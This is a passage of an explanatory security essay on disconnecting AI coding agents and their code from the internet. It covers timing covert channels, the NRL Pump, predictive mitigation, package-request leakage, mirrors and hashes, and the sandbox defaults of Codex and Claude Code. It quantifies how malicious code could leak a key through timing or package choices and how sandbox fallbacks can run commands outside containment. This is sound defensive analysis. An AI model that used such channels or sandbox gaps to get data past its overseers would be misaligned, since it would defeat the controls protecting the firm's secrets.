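Noise can also be used more selectively to protect the confirmations that computers send when they receive data. If the firm copies its table into the inner zone over an ordinary connection, the receiving computer confirms each piece. Malicious code there can affect how fast that computer accepts the data, and therefore when the confirmations arrive outside. A data diode removes this channel only by blocking the confirmations altogether.

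Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a middle course, known as the NRL Pump after the Naval Research Laboratory, where they worked. The Pump is a trusted machine between the two sides. For the firm, it would work as follows:

1. A machine in the outer zone sends a piece of the table to the Pump, which stores it in a *buffer*, a temporary holding area.
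2. The Pump confirms receipt to the sender itself. It waits a random time before doing so.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the piece to the inner zone and keeps its copy until the inner zone has confirmed receipt.
4. The Pump records how long the inner zone took. It uses a moving average of these times to set the range of the random delays in step 2.

The sender therefore never sees a confirmation from the inner zone, only random delays whose average follows the inner zone's recent speed. The Pump can't make the delays completely independent of that speed, because otherwise a sender that was always faster than the receiver would eventually fill the buffer.

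Averaging makes short messages particularly hard to send. Suppose the Pump averages over the last 50 confirmations and the code delays one of them by half a second. The average then changes by only 10 milliseconds, which an observer can hardly detect among much longer random delays. To produce a visible change, the code has to delay many confirmations in a row, and this sends perhaps one bit.

Moskowitz and Kang, who invented the Pump, say it doesn't sacrifice performance when both sides work at about the same speed, since the sender would have waited about that long anyway. They call it only "quasi-secure" because some information still gets through. Administrators can adjust the random delays to suit the secret. Like an inward diode, the Pump protects only data going in, so the summary still needs an output gate and a release schedule.

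### Predictive mitigation

A fixed schedule has to suit the slowest job, so it wastes time on all the others. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a gateway that starts with a fast schedule and slows it down if the program doesn't keep up. The gateway delays the program's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information, and it does this without relying on how the program works internally. The owner can choose any limit, but a lower one reduces performance.

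In a simple version, the gateway predicts that the program will have an output ready every second. If an output is ready early, the gateway holds it until the second is up. As long as the predictions are correct, the release schedule is entirely predictable, so an observer learns nothing from it. If the program has nothing ready at the predicted time, the gateway doubles the interval to two seconds, then to four after the next missed prediction, and so on.

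The observer learns something only from the moments when a prediction fails. There can't be many of these, because each failure uses up a whole interval and the intervals keep doubling. After *k* failures, at least 2ᵏ − 1 seconds have passed. In *T* seconds there are therefore at most log₂(*T* + 1) failures. Each of them happens in one of at most *T* seconds, so its timing carries no more than log₂ *T* bits. The total leakage is at most about

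log₂(*T* + 1) × log₂ *T* bits,

which grows far more slowly than *T* itself. The table compares this with a schedule that keeps one-second intervals however often the program is late. It rounds the number of failures down to a whole number.

| Running time | One-second intervals throughout | Intervals that double after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 bits | 130 bits |
| 1 day | 86,400 bits | 262 bits |
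| 1 year | 31.5 million bits | 598 bits |

Each time malicious code signals by deliberately failing, its output slows. After 16 failures, the intervals between outputs last more than 18 hours. The code needs nearly a day to send about as many bits as the firm's key contains, and after that it can send very little more.

But the same happens to harmless programs that are late by accident. Wu and Ford object that the doubling may lead to unlimited delays. If the firm's package server is slow one morning, the gateway could still be holding back its replies in the afternoon. An administrator could reset the schedule, but each reset lets malicious code miss deadlines again with only short delays, so the limit on leaked data then applies to each period between resets.

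*Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, extends the method to systems that answer requests. One reported result is about 30% more latency (waiting time) with a leakage of 850 bits. That is impressive for a busy service, but 850 bits is enough to send the firm's key three times. For a short job with one valuable secret, a single release at a fixed time is simpler and safer.

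### What researchers have measured, and from where

The speed of a real timing channel depends mostly on how close the observer is. Programs on the same physical machine share caches (small, fast memories), parts of the processor, main memory and disks, so one program can detect when another uses them heavily. The Multics engineers didn't calculate the speed of a channel that worked through the shared memory system, but the recollection on Multicians describes it as about as fast as electronic mail for short messages, which would have been more than fast enough to send a key.

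Isolated virtual machines still share hardware. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of correctness. One was a cache channel between programs on the same machine, and the other was a server's response times, measured remotely. They write that designers can provably eliminate storage channels in such a system, but that timing channels are still beyond formal proof, so researchers have to measure them.

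An observer across a network gets a much weaker signal. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, by Crosby, Wallach and Riedi, describes how researchers had earlier recovered a web server's 1,024-bit private key from small differences in its response times. The attack took roughly 1.4 million queries, or about 1,400 for each bit. It worked on a local network but not across the internet, where delays vary more. In another case, someone recovered an email password through two switches and a firewall, but the response times differed by 2 milliseconds, which is a large difference for a computer.

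The calculation with 4 bits per reply is a better guide to the firm's risk than the figure of 1,400 queries per bit. That figure comes from a server that leaked its key by accident, so the observer had to detect tiny differences in reply times. Malicious code in the inner zone works with the observer and can delay a reply by whole seconds, which is too long for ordinary internet delay to hide.

Deterland's tests lie between these cases, since they estimate the leakage of working programs under a schedule. On an ordinary four-core computer, the estimate for disk traffic was about a tenth of the theoretical limit. Wu and Ford think real attacks would stay far below that limit, except perhaps with the help of malicious code inside the victim's system. The firm has to plan for that exception, so it should use the limit, not the estimate.

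Some channels need no shared hardware or network. A computer behind an *air gap*, with no connection to other machines, still uses power and gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Malicious code can vary all of these to send data. But the attacker needs a receiver near enough to detect them, which requires access to the building or control of another device in the room. An attacker who has only published a malicious package on the internet normally has neither.

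If the only outside observer is beyond the gateway, they cannot use the fast channels through caches and memory. They can see the timing, number and size of the messages that cross, but the gateway controls all three. If the gateway releases one message of fixed size at a fixed time, the job's timing can convey at most 1 bit, through whether the result is late.

This assumption can fail on a rented cloud machine, because the attacker may be able to rent another virtual machine on the same physical computer, with its own internet connection. The malicious code can then signal to that virtual machine through the shared hardware, bypassing the firm's gateway. Deterland guards against this too, because it schedules all traffic from neighbouring virtual machines and removes their precise clocks. The more common remedy is to pay for a physical machine that no other customer uses. For the same reason,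 the firm shouldn't run its own exchange-rate job, which has internet access, on the machine that holds the customer table.

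## What disconnection costs legitimate work

The gateway's rules and schedules apply to legitimate code too. They have little effect on the firm's chart job because it needs only a table, 20 invoices and a few packages, which the firm can put into the inner zone beforehand. For many other jobs, it is harder to list in advance everything they will need.

### What honest code loses

Package installation usually fails first. A charting package depends on other packages, which have their own dependencies, so a single install command may download a dozen files from PyPI. If any is missing, the job stops.

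An AI assistant also loses access to online documentation, so it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may describe an older version of a package. It can recover some of the missing information from the installed package, whose source code often contains explanations.

Live data is harder to replace. Suppose the customer table lists sales in several currencies, and the code normally downloads today's exchange rates. If the download fails and the code falls back on last month's rates, the job still produces a chart, and perhaps nobody notices that the totals are wrong. Stopping with an error would be better.

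Disconnection also blocks tests that rely on outside services. Programmers often test billing software against a practice version of the billing company's website, which they can't reach from the inner zone. They can replace it with a small program that returns recorded replies. Tests against this program still find faults in the programmers' own code, but they don't detect changes the company has made to its website since the recording.

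The AI model that writes the code may be an outside service. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the files Claude reads go to Anthropic, or to another chosen provider, with or without a sandbox. If the assistant reads the customer table, disconnecting its code doesn't keep the table from that provider. The firm could show the assistant only the column names and a few invented rows, then run the finished code on the real table in the inner zone. But if the code fails on row 40,000, the assistant can't find out why unless the gateway releases the error message, which may contain data from that row.

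Legitimate code can also lose a lot of time, depending on how the network is blocked. In a container with no network interface, a connection attempt fails immediately. A filter that silently drops packets leaves the program waiting for a reply, and Linux by default keeps trying for about two minutes. A program that tries ten servers in turn would lose about 20 minutes before reporting an error. A filter that rejects connections avoids the wait. The error should also name the blocked site, as it does in Claude Code's sandbox, so that the model can identify what went wrong.

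To measure the total effect of disconnection on legitimate work, a researcher could give the same agent the same tasks with and without a connection, then compare how many it completes and how long it takes. Anthropic has counted permission prompts, and OpenAI has described delays to its research, but neither account includes this comparison.

### Connecting first and disconnecting later

The simplest way to restore package installation is to connect the environment to the internet first and disconnect it before the secret data arrives. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar process for the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in which a setup phase installs packages over the internet and the agent then works offline by default. But Codex makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts, presumably because setup may need a password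 for a company's private packages.

This protects the secrets from an agent that follows planted instructions, but not from a malicious package that runs during setup. The credential stealers of 2026 ran as soon as Python started. The firm should therefore give the setup phase only a short-lived, read-only password for its package server, and not the billing key.

Sometimes the code turns out to need another package halfway through. If the firm reconnects the environment at that point, the connection is open while the table is inside. It is safer to discard the environment and start again with a longer list of packages. Even this lets out some information, because the code requested the package after reading the table. A choice from a million package names can carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Sending the 256-bit key this way would take 13 restarts, and somebody at the firm would probably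 find that many suspicious for a chart.

### Fetching packages on request or in advance

A package proxy fetches each package when the code asks for it, so nearly everything on PyPI installs normally. But the code can now read the secrets while it chooses what to request. Each request can reveal about 20 bits to anyone who sees what the proxy fetches, and the code doesn't have to wait for a restart between requests. Thirteen requests are enough to leak the key, and many legitimate jobs make more than that. If the code can also choose among 100 versions of each package, each request can reveal 26.6 bits, and ten requests are enough.

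Code can still leak data through a proxy that fetches only approved packages. If the list has 200 packages and the proxy fetches each at most once, a single request carries at most 7.6 bits. But the code chooses which packages to request and in what order, and this choice can carry about 1,250 bits in total, nearly five times the size of the key. The code can also attack the proxy itself, which is connected to the internet, as in OpenAI's July incident.

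A *mirror* is a server that holds copies of packages. If the firm copies the same 200 packages into the inner zone before the job starts, and the mirror never fetches anything on request, the code can install any of them in any order. Outsiders learn nothing from its choices. They also can't learn anything about the table or the key from the list of packages, because the firm wrote the list before the code saw either.

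A full copy of PyPI takes up many terabytes, so most firms would copy only part of it. The code will then sometimes need a package that isn't there. If a firm updates its copy once a month, security fixes can arrive a month late. The delay also gives other people time to discover malicious versions, as GMO Flatt's three-day wait does.

The firm should base the updates on its own plans. If it adds whatever the code requested last month, code that has read the table determines part of the list, and each added name can again reveal about 20 bits.

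### Fixing downloads by hash

A *cryptographic hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents, often 256 bits long. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A developer can record the hash of every file a job needs and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match.

Nix and Bazel, two tools for building software, use this method. On Linux, Nix normally builds without a network connection, except to download files whose hashes are already in the build instructions. Bazel lets developers record a hash for each external archive and download the archives in a separate step before the build. The job gets exactly the files its developers listed, so it also behaves the same way next year.

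Checking a file's hash controls what comes in, but it doesn't stop data from going out. Untrusted code that performs the download could use its connection to send data away and still deliver the right file. So the gateway should do the downloading, from a list that the firm completed before the code saw any secrets.

A hash also doesn't show whether a file is harmless. If a developer had recorded her hashes before the malicious LiteLLM version appeared, every later installation would have used the older, clean version. But if she had updated her list during the two hours when the malicious version was on PyPI, the hash would have ensured that all her colleagues got that version.

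### Storing a copy of the web

A stored copy of web pages restores the assistant's access to documentation. Codex's web search uses one by default, taking results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages, so website owners don't learn what the assistant is looking for. OpenAI still receives the search terms, which could include the firm's key. It advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because stored pages, like live ones, can contain planted instructions.

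If the copy is in the inner zone, nobody outside sees the searches. The firm could easily keep the documentation for its 200 packages there. But stored pages can't provide today's exchange rates or be used to place an order with a real shop.

The server that holds the pages is another service the code could attack. In guidelines for training AI models published in September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers attack every service a model could touch, including the internet cache, to find flaws before the model does, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

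| Method | What the job gets back | What an outsider can learn from the code's requests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected setup, then no connection | Packages installed during setup | Nothing, if secrets arrive afterwards | Starting again when something is missing |
| Proxy that fetches on request | Nearly all packages | About 20 bits per request | A connected program to defend |
| Mirror filled in advance | Packages the firm has copied | Nothing | Choosing and updating the copies |
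| Downloads fixed by hash | Exactly the listed files | Nothing, if the list is complete beforehand | New hashes with every update |
| Stored web pages | Documentation and search | Nothing if the copy is in the inner zone, otherwise its operator sees the searches | Outdated pages, no live services |

For the chart job, I'd combine the mirror with hashes.

 The firm knows which packages it needs, and the hashes would expose any file that somebody had swapped on the way in.

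### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

A developer who builds none of this relies on her coding agent's defaults. The table lists them for Codex as of June 2026 and for Claude Code as of October 2026.

| Product | Internet access for the agent's commands | Who can open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's computer | Off | The developer, in the settings or by approving a command |
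| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, then off | Whoever configures the environment |
| Claude Code on the developer's computer | No network limits, because the sandbox is off | Once the sandbox is on, the developer approves each new site |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Sites on a default allowlist | Whoever configures the environment |

A Codex user working on her own computer can easily allow more network access than she intended. If she switches on network access in the settings, commands can reach the whole internet. To limit them to certain sites, she also has to switch on a separate proxy, which blocks every site she hasn't listed. She can have an AI reviewer answer approval requests for her. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

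In the cloud, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies", or no restriction. The user can also limit requests to three HTTP methods meant for reading. The preset contains 71 domains, including google.com and github.com, while a job that installs Python packages from PyPI needs two or three. OpenAI says that finding the right domains can take trial and error, and the preset saves users that trouble.

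Claude Code has more ways to run commands outside its sandbox. By default, if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already permits the command also permits the second attempt. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the second attempt runs without approval. Users can also list commands that always run outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, the same default that GitLab chose.

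An administrator can close most of these gaps. She can forbid the second attempt for everyone, which also makes Claude Code ignore any setting in a project's own files that would loosen the sandbox. A separate setting stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. But the sandbox covers only shell commands, so its list of sites doesn't limit Claude's built-in tool for reading web pages, which follows its own permission rules.

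### Fewer permission prompts

Isolation can also save work. Without a sandbox, Claude Code asks for permission before most commands. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in its internal use. With fewer prompts, users might give each one more attention.

Anthropic doesn't state how many people the figure covers, over what period, or whether they did the same kind of work before and after. Its employees know the product unusually well, and a customer whose tools work badly in the sandbox might see a smaller reduction. The figure also doesn't measure finished tasks or the quality of the remaining decisions. It comes from a sandbox that can connect to approved sites, so it doesn't show that complete disconnection would be as convenient.

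### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI is running the largest known test of working without the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October 2026, describes the company's new rule that its most advanced models train with no internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages instead. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The rule will stay until safeguards improve, but OpenAI hasn't explained what improvement would be enough.

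*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not managed full isolation, because tests still need some outside links to run and for staff to watch them. Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

In its best-known statement about cost, made on 18 August, before this rule existed, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident, it had paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. By mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. The September incident led to another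 pause, which lasted 11 days.

These delays are weak evidence of the burden of disconnection alone, because OpenAI was also strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring at the time. OpenAI doesn't give a total for the money or working hours involved. Much of the burden probably came from rebuilding systems that were already running, which a firm can avoid by starting with a disconnected design. OpenAI also has some reason to emphasize the burden, since it shows that the company takes the problem seriously.

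Scale is part of the difficulty. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who says that training runs need many different resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. Any list of what the work needs therefore goes out of date almost immediately. The engineer still considers the problem solvable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

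Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if a company took the stricter step of physically separating its data centres from the internet, its researchers would have to work on site, wherever in the world that is. He isn't sure the extra security would justify that burden, especially if only one company took it on. His objection applies much less to the October rule, which cuts off internet access for the models but not for the researchers.

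It is too early to tell whether models learn as well from stored pages as from the live web. An agent trained only on stored pages may do badly on a website that changes during a task.

### Strict isolation or exceptions

If isolation gets in the way too often, people may switch it off. Codex has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approval requests, and changes web search from stored to live results. Its full name begins with "dangerously", but it also has a short form, `--yolo`. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that Codex still blocked most sites after he had asked for full access. Nobody on the forum has confirmed his account, but he might well move the work to a machine with no restrictions.

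The opposite worry is that exceptions make the isolation ineffective. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* claims that the "Common dependencies" preset contains several ways for data to get out, and that researchers have demonstrated attacks that still work. PromptArmor is a security company and benefits from such warnings, but Anthropic similarly warns about its own product that any sandbox that allows outgoing connections can leak whatever the agent can read.

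The disagreement depends on two quantities. Let *d* be the share of jobs that people run with strict isolation switched off, and *h* the share of attacks that could get data out through a looser policy's exceptions. If attackers are equally likely to hit any job, strict isolation fails in a share *d* of attacks and the looser policy in a share *h*, so strict isolation is better as long as *d* is smaller than *h*.

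The value of *h* depends heavily on the attacker. The malicious Microsoft package sent stolen data to an outside address, and a short allowlist would probably have stopped it. Against attacks of this kind, *h* is close to zero, so strict isolation can be the worse policy even if only a few users switch it off. *h* can be higher when the attacker has read a preset allowlist and looked for a weak entry. If half of such attacks succeed, strict isolation is better unless people switch it off for more than half of their jobs.

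The firm can reduce both numbers. A good mirror gives employees fewer reasons to switch off the isolation, and an administrator can remove their ability to do so. She can't stop an employee from copying the table to a laptop and working there, which also counts toward *d*, so making the approved environment convenient also improves security. For exceptions, allowing two sites that somebody has checked is far better than allowing 71 unchecked ones.

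### Jobs that suit full disconnection

Full disconnection works best when the firm can name all the inputs before the job starts. Such jobs include drawing charts, calculating statistics, converting files, building software from fixed packages, and running tests that need no outside service. Research on health records also fits, since the records and the statistical software are known in advance.

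Some jobs need the internet but no secrets. An assistant that looks for newer versions of the firm's packages has to search the live index, but it can run in a separate environment without the table or the key. Web research and tests against a public service can usually run there too. The firm can then copy what it needs into the inner zone, as it would with a day's exchange rates.

The hard cases need private data and an outside connection at the same time. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills has to read private records and contact the billing company while the customer waits, and nobody can predict which invoice it will need next. It would be useless if disconnected. The firm has to give it a few narrow operations through the gateway, such as `fetch_invoice`, and accept that the assistant's choice of invoice can reveal a few bits of information each time.
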